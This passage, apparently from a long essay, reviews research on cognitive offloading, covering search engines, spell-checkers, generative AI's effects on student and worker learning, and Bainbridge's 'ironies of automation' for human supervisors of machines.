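where *p* is the probability that the memory will be useful, *G* is the gain if it is, and *C* is the cost of retrieving it. The same reasoning applies to learning a fact in the first place. If memorising a dialling code takes two minutes and looking it up takes thirty seconds, learning it saves time only for someone who will need it more than four times. For most people, knowing where to find it is enough.

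The calculation comes out differently for 7 × 8, which people use constantly. It also misses some of the value of knowing things, because it counts the seconds saved on each search but not the occasions when a person would never have thought to search. A doctor who knows that two drugs interact may notice the danger while reading a prescription, but one who doesn't know has to suspect an interaction before looking it up, however easy the search is. People can't always tell in advance which facts they will need in this way.

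The reply therefore works best for isolated facts that people rarely need and know when to look up. Most of the memory experiments used such facts, so forgetting them would do little harm to anyone's reasoning. The autism text is a better example of knowledge that a person might use to understand a problem, and searching reduced what people learned there too.

How people search may matter as much as whether they do. In *Answer First or Google First?*, a 2021 paper by Saskia Giebl and colleagues that KQED describes, some participants tried to solve a computer programming problem before using Google, while others could search immediately. Those who tried first did better, and the benefit was larger for people with programming experience. Trying first makes people recall what they know, which gives them something to connect the answer to, and people who know more have more to recall. But trying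 first also takes the effort that a search engine would have saved. In the same team's follow-up study, four out of five participants preferred to search first.

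## Spell-checkers and writing

People can choose whether to look up a fact, but a writer has to spell every word. Spelling is also only one part of a harder task, which includes choosing ideas, supporting them and putting them in order. A spell-checker takes over some of the spelling and, unlike AI that writes whole texts, leaves the rest to the writer. Spell-checkers therefore offer a fairly direct test of reinvestment. If writers reinvest the effort they save, their essays should be better argued and organised as well as better spelled.

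### Why spelling might get in the way

A writer who stops to work out how to spell "necessary" may forget how the sentence was going to end. The usual theory is that spelling and composing compete for working memory, so people who find spelling hard have less of it left for ideas. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Spelling Instruction* (Barth, 2014) gives this as one reason why spelling matters, and another is that readers often rate the ideas in a text as poorer when it contains misspellings. A spell-checker could therefore raise an essay's mark without changing the thinking in it, so a fair test has to separate changes in the writer's thinking from readers' reactions to the spelling.

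People with dyslexia, a learning difficulty that affects reading and spelling, should gain the most from spell-checkers. *Use of Spellcheck in Text Production by College Students with Dyslexia* (O'Rourke, Connelly and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which 28 per cent of the revisions made by adults with dyslexia concerned spelling, compared with less than 2 per cent for other adults. It also cites research in which children with dyslexia did as well as their classmates when they dictated their texts. That fits the theory, although dictation spares children the handwriting as well as the spelling.

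For children in general, the link looks weaker. Torkildsen, Morken and colleagues (2015) logged third-graders' keystrokes and found that those who typed more fluently tended to write longer, better-structured stories. A similar study of 101 Norwegian sixth-graders found that those who paused longer mid-word developed their themes slightly less well, but found no other link between fluency and the quality of the content. Both results are correlations, and a child who types easily may write better for other reasons, such as having read more.

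*The Effects of Automatic Spelling Correction Software on Understanding and Comprehension* (Hiscox, Leonavičiūtė and Humby, 2014) came closer to testing whether not having to think about spelling frees working memory. In three sessions, each a week apart, 49 university students, 22 of them with dyslexia, typed passages from crime novels as a recording dictated them. In one session, software automatically corrected many of their misspellings. In another, they had to correct their own errors with only Word's ordinary checker to help. In the other, the researchers told them not to worry about spelling. About six hours after each session, the students received questions about the passage.

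Students with dyslexia answered more questions correctly after using the automatic spell-checker than after correcting their own errors. The gain came mainly from questions that required them to work something out, such as the season the story was set in. But they did about as well on those questions when they had ignored their spelling. The benefit seems to have come from not having to make corrections, and a teacher could also spare students that work by asking for a rough draft. Students without dyslexia showed no reliable benefit from the software.

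The researchers had told everyone to expect questions about the content, so, as in the pattern-copying experiments, people knew what to use their spare attention for. Taking dictation also doesn't require people to come up with their own ideas, so the experiment shows that not having to think about spelling can improve understanding, but not that it improves composing.

### Fewer errors, and different ones

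Early spell-checkers helped weak spellers less than one might expect. *Spelling Checkers and Students with Learning Disabilities* (MacArthur, 1996) reports that, in two studies of 82 pupils with learning disabilities, the pupils corrected 37 per cent of their errors with a checker and 9 per cent without one. According to O'Rourke and colleagues, the pupils had a paper dictionary when they worked without a checker, so the dictionary was little use to them.

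The spell-checkers missed about 30 per cent of the errors. Many of these were real words in the wrong place, such as "there" for "their", which a program that only compares each word with a dictionary cannot detect. When the software did flag a misspelling, it failed to suggest the right word in about 42 per cent of cases. Pupils sometimes didn't recognise the right word when it was in the list of suggestions.

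College students made the same kind of partial improvement in Riano and Margolin's *But spell checker always corrects witch words eye misspelled* (2017). Sixty-four students corrected a prepared story and wrote one of their own, with or without a checker. Those with a checker made fewer spelling errors in their own stories, but confused words that sound alike just as often. Poor spellers were more likely than good spellers to say they put less effort into spelling when they had the checker. These self-reports are evidence of freed capacity, but the study did not measure whether the students put the effort into anything else.

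*Does Spelling Still Matter—and If So, How Should It Be Taught?* (Pan, Rickard and Bjork, 2021) compares two large surveys of American student papers, published in 1988 and 2008. Misspelling was by far the most common error in the first survey but only the fifth most common in the second. Wrong words had taken first place, partly because writers picked unsuitable words from the spell-checker's suggestions. The overall error rate did not fall; it was 2.26 per 100 words in the first survey and 2.45 in the second. If students had used the attention they saved on spelling to proofread, we would expect fewer errors of other kinds. They may have spent it on content instead, which an error count would not measure. The two sets of papers may also have differed in ways unrelated to spell-checkers.

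### Learning from corrections

A spell-checker could teach spelling, since it points out an error as the writer makes it. It could also take away the practice people need to learn to spell. The outcome seems to depend partly on what the software leaves the writer to do.

In an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2017), 88 Taiwanese university students proofread an English text containing 23 misspellings. One group had no help. The other three saw the errors underlined in red, and one of them also had a menu of possible spellings, while another had an electronic dictionary. Immediately afterwards, when all the students proofread a similar text without help, the three groups that had seen the underlining were better at finding and correcting errors than the group that had not. A day later, all three were still better at finding errors, but only the groups that had used the menu or the dictionary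 were still better at correcting them.

Lin and colleagues concluded that people learn more when they put effort into searching for the right word, but effort cannot be the whole explanation. Students who had only the underlining had to work hard to search their own memories, and nothing showed them the right answer if they didn't know it. People may need both to look for the correct spelling and to find it.

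*Can a 'pedagogical' spellchecker improve spelling accuracy in L2 Spanish?* (Blázquez-Carretero and Woore, 2021) tested the effect of software that removes the search for the correct spelling. Adults learning Spanish typed dictated sentences on five consecutive days. One group used Microsoft Word, which automatically corrected half of the spelling patterns under study and offered a menu for the other half. Another group used a checker designed for learners, which gave the correct spelling and a brief rule. For "differente", the rule was that no Spanish word contains a double *f*. A third group had no checker.

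Three days after the last session, the 82 remaining learners took a dictation test without a checker. The Word group had improved on the words they had corrected from the menu (effect size 0.70), but not reliably on those Word had corrected for them (0.32). The learners who had worked without a checker did not improve reliably on either set of words (0.36 and 0.23). Blázquez-Carretero and Woore suggest that people often don't notice automatic corrections and so can't learn from them.

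The checker that explained its corrections worked best. Its users' errors fell from 11.0 to 4.7 out of a possible 26, compared with 11.7 to 8.4 for the Word group and 10.5 to 8.8 for those with no checker. Its users did not take noticeably longer on the exercises. This checker gave them the right spelling directly, so the result counts against the idea that people must find the answer for themselves. Understanding why an answer is right may be just as useful.

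Beginners can learn from feedback too. In *Learning to spell in second grade using the spelling checker* (2007), Bosman and colleagues had Dutch second-graders type words on a computer that gave no feedback, told them only whether a word was right, or suggested corrections. The children learned something from typing alone but improved substantially more with feedback. Suggestions helped more with native Dutch words than with borrowed ones, for which the software's suggestions were worse.

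These results resemble the experiment in which children who knew few multiplication facts learned more by working out answers than by reading them off a calculator. They don't establish that checkers cause deskilling. In the Spanish experiment, automatic correction left people no worse than before, and the tests came within days. None of these experiments tested people who had relied on a checker for years and then had to do without it.

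Losing spelling practice might also affect reading. *Does spelling instruction make students better spellers, readers, and writers?* (Graham and Santangelo, 2014) pooled 53 studies with 6,037 pupils and found that teaching spelling also improved reading, with an effect size of 0.44. If so, spelling is like number facts, a routine skill that supports other skills. Pan and colleagues caution that other researchers have criticised the methods used to reach this finding. The studies also compared taught pupils with untaught ones, so they don't show what happens when a school gives pupils a spell-checker and keeps teaching spelling.

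### Does the writing get better?

Supporters of the theory can cite many studies of word processors. Bangert-Drowns (1993), in *The Word Processor as an Instructional Tool*, pooled 32 studies in which two groups of students received identical writing lessons but only one group used a word processor. The quality of that group's writing improved. But a word processor also lets writers move paragraphs, delete sentences and produce a clean copy without starting again, and any of these could improve an essay. The same problem affects Morphy and Graham's *Word processing programs and weaker writers/readers* (2012), a meta-analysis of research on students who struggle with reading or writing. Much of the research is also old. *The Effect of Computers on Student Writing*, another meta-analysis, counted more than 200 studies of word processing, over half of which predated modern programs with menus.

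If spelling takes attention away from ideas, teaching children to spell should improve what they write. Graham and Santangelo found that spelling instruction had a large effect (0.94) on how well pupils spelled words when writing, but this doesn't show that their ideas or structure improved.

O'Rourke and colleagues did isolate the spell-checker's effect on an essay's content. Eighteen British students with dyslexia and 18 without each wrote two 15-minute essays in Word, one with the checker on and one with it off. One topic was whether relying on technology will make people worse at thinking for themselves. Before anyone rated the essays, the researchers corrected all misspellings and wrong words so that raters judged only reasoning, evidence, organisation and language. Quality scores ran from 1 to 6.

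| Measure | Dyslexia, checker off | Dyslexia, checker on | No dyslexia, checker off | No dyslexia, checker on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | 4.35% | 0.03% | 0.82% | 0.17% |
| Wrong words | 0.39% | 0.98% | 0.35% | 0.32% |
| Essay quality | 3.06 | 3.33 | 3.11 | 3.39 |

The checker eliminated nearly all misspellings, a far better result than MacArthur's pupils got with 1980s software. It also seems to have introduced some errors. Students with dyslexia used more than twice as many wrong words with the checker on, and one wrote "mental arrhythmia", probably meaning "mental arithmetic".

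Essay quality rose by just over a quarter of a point in both groups, which could easily be due to chance. The study was too small to support O'Rourke and colleagues' conclusion that the checker does not affect quality beyond spelling. The gain corresponds to an effect size of about 0.27, similar to the calculator's effect on problem solving, and a study of 36 people would miss a true effect of that size roughly two times in three. Even without the checker, the students with dyslexia wrote essays that were no worse than the comparison group's, so poor spelling may not have been holding back their ideas. The students with dyslexia had also spent longer at university, which may have helped them.

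The claim that spell-checkers free writers to think about ideas and structure is almost untested. Researchers have pooled dozens of classroom comparisons of calculators and problem solving, but the evidence on spell-checkers' effect on ideas and structure comes mainly from one experiment with 36 students, each of whom wrote one short essay with the checker. O'Rourke and colleagues found "remarkably few studies" even of how well checkers reduce errors in people's own writing.

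### When the checker is wrong

There is better evidence on whether writers notice a checker's mistakes. Dennis Galletta and colleagues (2005) had 65 students edit a business letter in Word, some with the spelling and grammar checker on and others with it off. They used verbal scores on university admissions tests to class the students as stronger or weaker writers. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported the results for the 33 undergraduates.

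| Undergraduates | Average errors, checker off | Average errors, checker on |
|---|---|---|
| Higher verbal scores | 5 | 16 |
| Lower verbal scores | 12.3 | 17 |

Stronger writers lost nearly all their advantage when they used the software. This result exaggerates the harm a checker does in ordinary use, because the letter contained equal numbers of errors that Word flagged, errors it missed, and correct passages it wrongly flagged, so Word was wrong in two-thirds of the cases that counted. Word helped with the errors it flagged correctly, and weaker writers caught up with stronger ones on these. When it flagged correct text, both groups followed its advice and did worse. Stronger writers also overlooked about twice as many of the errors Word missed as they did without the software.

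Galletta and colleagues thought the stronger writers had become lazy and stopped looking. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, offer another explanation. A good speller may hesitate over "role-out", see no red line, and decide it must be right. A poor speller would not have hesitated, so the missing line makes no difference. Gadala and colleagues cite a similar pattern in the reading of breast X-rays, where computer prompts made the more able readers worse at detecting difficult cancers. Telling people to try harder might help if they are lazy, but not if they are already paying attention and trust the software to settle a doubt.

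Students who were better at arithmetic noticed more of the calculators' false answers. Verbal skill gave much less protection against spell-checker errors, perhaps because a calculator displays its wrong answer, whereas a checker that misses an error displays nothing. Writers who know how to spell a word can still miss the error if they take the lack of a warning to mean the word is correct.

People also seem to be poor judges of how well they work with these tools. In *Effects of trust and perceived self efficacy on aided judgement* (2025), participants judged language using a fictional editing aid. They were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but overconfident overall. Gadala and colleagues had 47 people edit texts with a simulated checker set to different levels of sensitivity. A more sensitive setting catches more errors but also flags more correct words. On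 easier texts, better spellers made 30 per cent fewer mistakes with a more sensitive setting. Yet participants were not significantly more likely to prefer the setting that had helped them more.

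## Generative AI and the handing over of reasoning

A spell-checker corrects spelling and leaves the writer to decide what to argue, but a language model can also supply the argument. It can take over framing, planning and judging along with the routine work, so people may hand over the thinking that offloading is supposed to make room for. Researchers have run several experiments on how well people learn or reason after using such a model, and the results conflict.

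### Where the calculator analogy breaks down

Supporters of AI in schools often compare it to the calculator. Voinea and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called AI "a more extreme version" of the same change. They partly accept the comparison because either tool can help or harm learning, depending on how teachers and pupils use it. But the comparison fails when it comes to how much each tool can do. A pupil using a calculator still has to frame the problem and interpret the answer, whereas one using a language model can hand over the whole chain of reasoning in a single request.

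In the coach problem, for example, pupils still had to interpret the calculator's answer of 7.452380952. A language model can generate the answer that the school needs eight coaches and will have 23 spare places. That answer looks complete, so the pupil has no reason to think about the digits after the decimal point.

A generative model's answers are also harder to check than a calculator's, which are right if the user enters the right sum. A model can give a fluent but wrong answer even to a well-phrased question, so its users have more to check, and they may have had less practice at the thinking that checking requires.

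But people don't have to hand everything over to a model, even if it can do everything. A student can ask it for a finished essay or ask it why an argument fails. The experiments therefore need to show what people ask for, as well as how well they perform afterwards.

### Practising with answers on request

In the best-known trial, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues followed about 1,000 students in Turkish high-school mathematics classes for a semester (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, 2025). Some practised with unrestricted access to GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers instead of solutions, and some without AI.

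*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) reports that unrestricted access to AI raised students' practice scores by 48 per cent but lowered their scores in a later exam without AI by 17 per cent, which would turn a score of 60 into about 50. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports that students asked for a solution at least once in most practice conversations with the unrestricted AI, and did not realise that their performance had suffered.

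According to Maier and colleagues, the version that gave hints prevented the loss in unaided performance, though other researchers say it did so only partially. Students who used it did no better in the exam than students who had practised without AI.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss in much shorter experiments, which also measured whether people gave up. In the first experiment, American adults worked through 12 fraction problems, and some of the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The AI already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem and were not penalized for wrong answers.

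People who had used the AI did worse on the last three problems, but the comparison was unfair. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with the AI could reach three by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 26 per cent of the control group and only 3 per cent of the AI group, so more people who were weak at fractions probably remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues based exclusions on a test taken before anyone had the AI. The third experiment used reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admissions test.

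| Final three problems, without AI | Correct, after using AI | Correct, control group | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The fairer comparison reduced the gap on fractions from 17 points to 6. In that experiment, the difference in skipping could be due to chance. In the other two experiments, skipping can explain at most about half of the gap in correct answers, so people also made more mistakes on the problems they attempted.

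Scores differed widely depending on how people had used the AI. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later got 65 per cent of the problems right. The 27 per cent who had asked for hints or clarification got 76 per cent right, almost the same as the control group. The few who said they had not used the AI did best, with 89 per cent. These groups had similar scores on the earlier test, but that test had only three easy problems and may well have missed differences in ability or motivation.

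Liu and colleagues suggest that people who have watched an AI solve problems in seconds find their own work slow by comparison. People who never work alone may also fail to learn what they can do, which would fit the finding that players in the reminder game underrated their own memory. Both explanations are untested. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and participants started the final problems immediately after losing access to the AI. Some may simply have been annoyed, and they had little reason to carry on because their pay did not depend on correct answers.

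### Learning a new skill at work

Adults doing fractions for a small fee may behave differently from professionals learning something they could use. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 software engineers two coding tasks that required Trio, an unfamiliar add-on for the programming language Python that helps a program do several things at once. One task was to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran. Half of the engineers had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone was told to work as fast as possible, had up to 35 minutes, and then took a quiz without AI.

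The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent, according to InfoQ (2026). This is an effect size of 0.74, much larger than any average effect in the calculator research. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, because some participants spent a lot of time writing questions to the assistant, and a difference that small could be due to chance. On average, these engineers learned less without clearly saving time, so their use of AI met neither the first condition nor the third.

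The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which Shen and Tamkin included because people need that skill to supervise code written by AI. They think the control group learned more because its members ran into errors and had to resolve them. The quiz left out code writing, which they expect to matter less as AI improves, so the loss was not in a skill that AI is about to make unnecessary.

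More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, but their general experience did not prevent the loss. This complicates the contrast between the accountant who can safely use a calculator and the child who can't, because an experienced worker becomes a beginner again whenever the tools change.

Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to sort the AI users into six patterns. In the three more successful patterns, average quiz scores ranged from 65 to 86 per cent. The highest-scoring group had the AI write code and then asked it questions until they understood the result. In the other three patterns, averages ranged from 24 to 39 per cent. People who delegated everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, but averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. The groups averaged only four or so people each, and participants chose their own way of working, so better programmers may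 have asked better questions.

### Homework before and after ChatGPT

In each of these experiments, researchers gave people the AI. Rismanchian and colleagues instead looked for signs of what students do on their own, using ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. The researchers, most of whom work for its publisher, McGraw Hill, compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require the student to read and adjust a graph on the screen.

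Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the time students spent on word problems and the time they spent on graph problems had followed nearly the same trend. Over the next eleven quarters, time on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 27 per cent among college students, 31 per cent among high-school students and 9 per cent among middle-school students. It did not change detectably among ten- and eleven-year-olds, who probably have less access to chatbots. In college placement tests, students also got faster at word problems when they were unsupervised, but not when they were supervised. If they had become faster at algebra, they would have been faster under supervision too.

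The researchers measured learning with 6,698 answers to questions that the platform assigned at random in supervised placement tests. The odds of a correct answer, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, fell by 25 per cent for word problems relative to graph problems. For a student who used to get 80 per cent right, the odds would drop from 4 to 3, or 75 per cent right. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* describes a fall from 80 to 60 per cent, but that would be a much larger drop in the odds than 25 per cent. The paper's estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2 to 44 per cent. In unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer rose by 85 per cent.

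Rismanchian and colleagues could not see whether any student used AI. The practice times and the test answers come from separate sets of records, so the study does not show that the students who rushed their practice were the ones who later did badly. But the timing, the effect of supervision and the opposite results in the two kinds of test are hard to explain unless students were using AI.

The records also provide rare evidence of how students used the time they saved. Time spent on graph problems, which students still had to do themselves, stayed about the same, so there is no sign that they reinvested that time within the platform. They may have spent it on other subjects or on harder mathematics elsewhere.

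### When people learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, ran a careful experiment with 211 undergraduates and got a different result. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Half could use any AI tool and received a ChatGPT account. All the students then took a short test without AI. About a week later, they took another test and wrote a new essay on the same topic, again without AI.

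| Outcome | Gain from AI access, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Essay written while AI was available | 0.34 |
| Test immediately afterwards, without AI | 0.28 |
| Test one week later, without AI | 0.21 |
| Essay one week later, without AI | 0.24 |

The last result is particularly relevant to higher-order thinking because the essays required students to analyse how concepts were related and support their argument with evidence. In a typical question, students had to decide which of three obstacles to carbon capture was the most serious. Graders judged the essays on accuracy, relevance and organisation as well as style. A gain of 0.24 means that, a week after losing access to AI, the average student who had used it wrote a better essay than about 59 per cent of the others.

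There is also some evidence that students reinvested time saved on writing. Both groups spent the same total time learning, but students with AI reported spending about 5 percentage points less of it on writing and 4 points more on reading and searching for information. The shift is small, and writing is arguably harder than reading and searching, so students may have moved their effort towards learning the material rather than towards higher-order thinking.

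As with the engineers, the benefit depended on what people handed over. Contractor and Reyes classed 61 per cent of the AI users as working with the AI, mainly by asking for explanations, 9 per cent as having it do the work, and 27 per cent as doing both. Students who had the AI do the work submitted better essays in the first session, but this advantage had disappeared a week later. Again, students chose how to use the AI, so the comparison may partly reflect existing differences between them.

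Other experiments have found benefits that last when people work without the tool. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which an AI writing tool showed people good examples of cover letters. They put less effort into practising than others did, yet later wrote better letters unaided than people who had searched the web or received feedback from human editors. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of patent lawyers in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. This fits the view that people with a foundation can learn from a machine's work, and it is consistent with the evidence that stronger pupils seemed less affected by calculators.

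Some of the disagreement between experiments may come from what participants were trying to achieve. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, warned them that assessments would follow, and tied their pay to performance. Students could not leave until 50 minutes had passed, so they gained little by finishing early. Shen and Tamkin told engineers to work as fast as they could, and Liu and colleagues paid people the same regardless of performance.

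The pattern-copying experiments suggest that this explanation is right. If so, generative AI can free time for learning, but people use the time that way when learning is their goal and they gain nothing by leaving early. Homework often meets neither condition. But the experiments also differed in their participants, tasks and AI systems, and nobody has yet varied only the goal.

### The "offloading paradox"

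One widely shared finding seems to support the claim directly. Hardman's *The "Cognitive Offloading" Paradox*, a newsletter for workplace training designers, reports that students who delegated substantial work to AI learned more deeply, and that this benefit depends on deliberately using the freed capacity to question assumptions and build arguments. A brief retelling makes this sound like an experiment in which students delegated their routine work, received guidance on what to do with the time, and then reasoned better.

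The Center for Engaged Learning lists the study behind it as Shaofeng Wang and Hao Zhang's *Pedagogical Partnerships with Generative AI in Higher Education* (2026). By Hardman's own account, it surveyed 912 students in China, Europe and the United States. The students answered questions about how much they treated AI as a partner, two weeks later about how they used it, and two weeks after that about their learning. The researchers did not assign anyone to delegate more or guide anyone in using the time saved.

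The outcome was "transformative learning", meaning how far students had questioned old assumptions and changed how they understood their subjects. Students who reported offloading one standard deviation more scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on it. Critically checking the AI's output had a somewhat stronger link (0.44). The data come from a questionnaire rather than a reasoning test, and an enthusiastic student might report more offloading, more checking and more learning.

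Wang and Zhang conclude in their abstract that strategic offloading beyond certain thresholds "liberates mental resources for higher-order reflection". The threshold comes from a U-shaped curve that they looked for after their main analysis. On average, students who offloaded a little reported less transformative learning than those who offloaded nothing or a great deal. Hardman uses this to advise offloading "substantially, or not at all", and suggests that the studies showing harm measured half-hearted use.

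Liu and colleagues' results contradict that suggestion, because people who asked for complete answers did worst and people who asked only for hints did about as well as those without AI. Both findings could hold if the effect depends on which work people delegate. A student trying to criticise a theory may benefit from handing over the sorting of sources, but handing over fractions can't help someone learn fractions. The survey gives a reason to test this idea, which would require assigning students to delegate different amounts of work and then measuring their reasoning without AI.

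### What the pooled results measured

Voinea and colleagues summarise four recent meta-analyses of learning with language models. All four found moderate to large benefits for achievement and moderate benefits for higher-order reasoning. But most of the experiments in these analyses lasted only weeks and had no follow-up.

These averages, at least as Voinea and colleagues report them, do not separate tests that students took with the AI from tests they took without it. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 69 studies as an example of research that pays too little attention to this difference. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Fan and colleagues with 117 participants in which ChatGPT raised essay scores but had no detectable effect on how much participants learned or could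 apply elsewhere.

A newer meta-analysis by Xu and colleagues (2026) did separate performance with AI from independent performance. Hardman reports that across 35 studies, the effect size was 0.75 with AI and 0.37 without it. The gain without AI was about half as large, but it was still larger than the one Contractor and Reyes found, and it is evidence against the view that AI usually leaves people worse off.

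The reliability of that figure is uncertain. Many of the experiments behind such averages tested purpose-built tutors or lessons designed around AI, rather than students using a chatbot on their own. Kewenig and colleagues cite a warning that publication bias and differences between studies make any overall verdict premature. The average also varies by skill. Maier and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of coding studies that found higher productivity with AI but no significant effect on learning.

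### Two studies that attracted wide attention

Michael Gerlich's *AI tools in society* (2025) surveyed 666 people and found that those who used AI more often scored lower on critical thinking and reported more offloading. The pattern was strongest among younger participants. Gerlich questioned everyone at one point in time, so the results cannot show whether AI use weakens critical thinking or people who dislike hard thinking use AI more. Education and age could also affect both AI use and critical thinking. Most of the AI studies that Žnidarič and colleagues found have the same cross-sectional design and rely on self-reports even more than studies of older technology do.

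Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing cause and effect in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They recorded the brain activity of 54 adults who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without help. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity between brain regions and was the worst at quoting its own essays. The researchers called this "cognitive debt".

The memory result is plausible but unsurprising, because people tend to forget text they did not write. Weaker connectivity while ChatGPT was doing much of the writing may only mean that people were doing less, which is the purpose of offloading. The important question is what happens when they go back to writing alone, but only 18 people took part in the session where participants switched conditions. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) point out in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*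 that neither this experiment nor Gerlich's survey establishes a lasting decline.

### Getting people to think first

If the loss comes mostly from asking for finished answers, a tool might prevent it by withholding them. The tutor in Turkey gave hints instead, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude now offer learning modes that guide students with questions. But a student who wants the answer can open an ordinary chatbot. Maier and colleagues also cite evidence that withholding answers can discourage weaker learners and make them more dependent on the system.

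They therefore tested whether people would choose to hand over less of their reasoning. In August 2026, 704 British adults practised ten fraction problems with an AI assistant and then took a test of six more without AI. The assistant explained how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only when people explicitly asked for it. After each problem, some participants read a short message about how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their own practice, but the message did not tell them to ask for less. Others earned more points if they relied on the assistant less.

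| Practice condition | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Correct in the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

Feedback reduced requests for answers and raised test scores compared with AI without feedback. The improvement was statistically significant in a one-sided test but would narrowly miss significance in a two-sided one. People with feedback still did no better than people who had never had the AI. The feedback seems to have worked by breaking the habit of asking for full answers. After asking for one, people without feedback asked for the next one 70 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent of the time for people with feedback.

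The points did not significantly reduce requests for full answers. They made people ask for help less often overall, and may have discouraged useful questions too. Unlike the payments in the reminder game, the points had no cash value.

AI access alone did no significant harm in this experiment, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a loss like the one Liu and colleagues found. Maier and colleagues think that having to ask for the answer affected the result. Fewer than 40 per cent of their AI-only group ever asked for it, whereas 61 per cent of Liu and colleagues' participants used the AI mainly for answers. A small obstacle may be enough to make people try a problem themselves.

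Kewenig and colleagues applied a similar idea to office work, with a design that directs effort to planning, a form of higher-order thinking. They had 297 workers write two policy or consulting briefs with GPT-5.3. For the first brief, half used a version that, before drafting anything, asked them who the reader was, what the brief should achieve and how to break the task into parts. For the second, everyone used the ordinary version.

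The briefs written after planning were better, with an effect size of 0.29. When the same people wrote a second brief without the planning questions, their work was still better, with an effect size of 0.21. An AI scored the briefs, but human raters who read a sample also preferred the planners' work, especially for how practical the proposals were. In the second task, the planners gave the AI clearer goals and broke the work into more explicit steps.

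Workers wrote both briefs with AI, so the experiment does not show whether they became better at planning or arguing without it. It does show that workers can learn to direct AI more carefully, a skill the promised supervisory jobs would need. Many did not plan unless asked to. In the second task, 37 per cent of those who had used the planning questions and 44 per cent of the others pasted in at least half of the task reminder or scenario as a prompt.

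Three days later, 65 per cent of the planners who answered a follow-up survey could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 46 per cent of the ordinary users who answered. Almost half of all participants did not reply, and the test was easy, but it is still striking that over half of the ordinary users who replied failed it.

Kewenig and colleagues cite two other experiments on starting work without AI. In one, students who had to produce their own ideas before consulting a model gained nothing immediately but improved most on a later task without the model. In the other, people who had enough time and started without AI kept more of their critical thinking and memory of the material. Trying a programming problem before using Google had a similar benefit.

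Thinking first also takes up some of the time AI saves. Kewenig and colleagues' planners spent 28 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16 for the others. They found the work more demanding, felt less in control and rated the AI as less helpful, even though their briefs were better. Workers who judge a tool by how easy it makes the job may therefore turn off the planning questions.

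## What people think about and forget when they supervise machines

The workers and students in the AI experiments used their tools for minutes or hours. Airline pilots and the operators of power stations and chemical plants have supervised machines for whole careers, and their work resembles the supervisory roles that executives now promise to people whose tasks go to AI. The research on pilots also includes a record of what people were thinking about while a machine did the routine work, which the studies of calculators, GPS and search engines lack.

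### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why supervising a machine is harder than it looks. She argued that engineers automate the tasks they know how to and leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of the others. Usually the operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Taking over from a machine requires skills that watching it does not exercise. An experienced operator brings a chemical process to a new temperature with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too far and overshoots the other way. Because such skills fade without use, an operator who has spent years watching the controls may handle them like a beginner. The operator also takes over only when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation.

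Knowledge of the process fades too. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Operators who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a supervisor who has to step in during an emergency has no time for that.

If Bainbridge is right, condition 3 fails because people stay able to do the hard parts of a job by doing the easy parts. A machine that takes over the easy parts can therefore make the hard parts harder.

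She also doubted that people can monitor well. Laboratory research had found that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators log the readings does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

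Even with perfect concentration, an operator could not fully check a computer's decisions. An employer installs the computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check them. The operator cannot work through them at the computer's speed and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which revisits her argument, points out that someone who had never run the process would not know what to look for.

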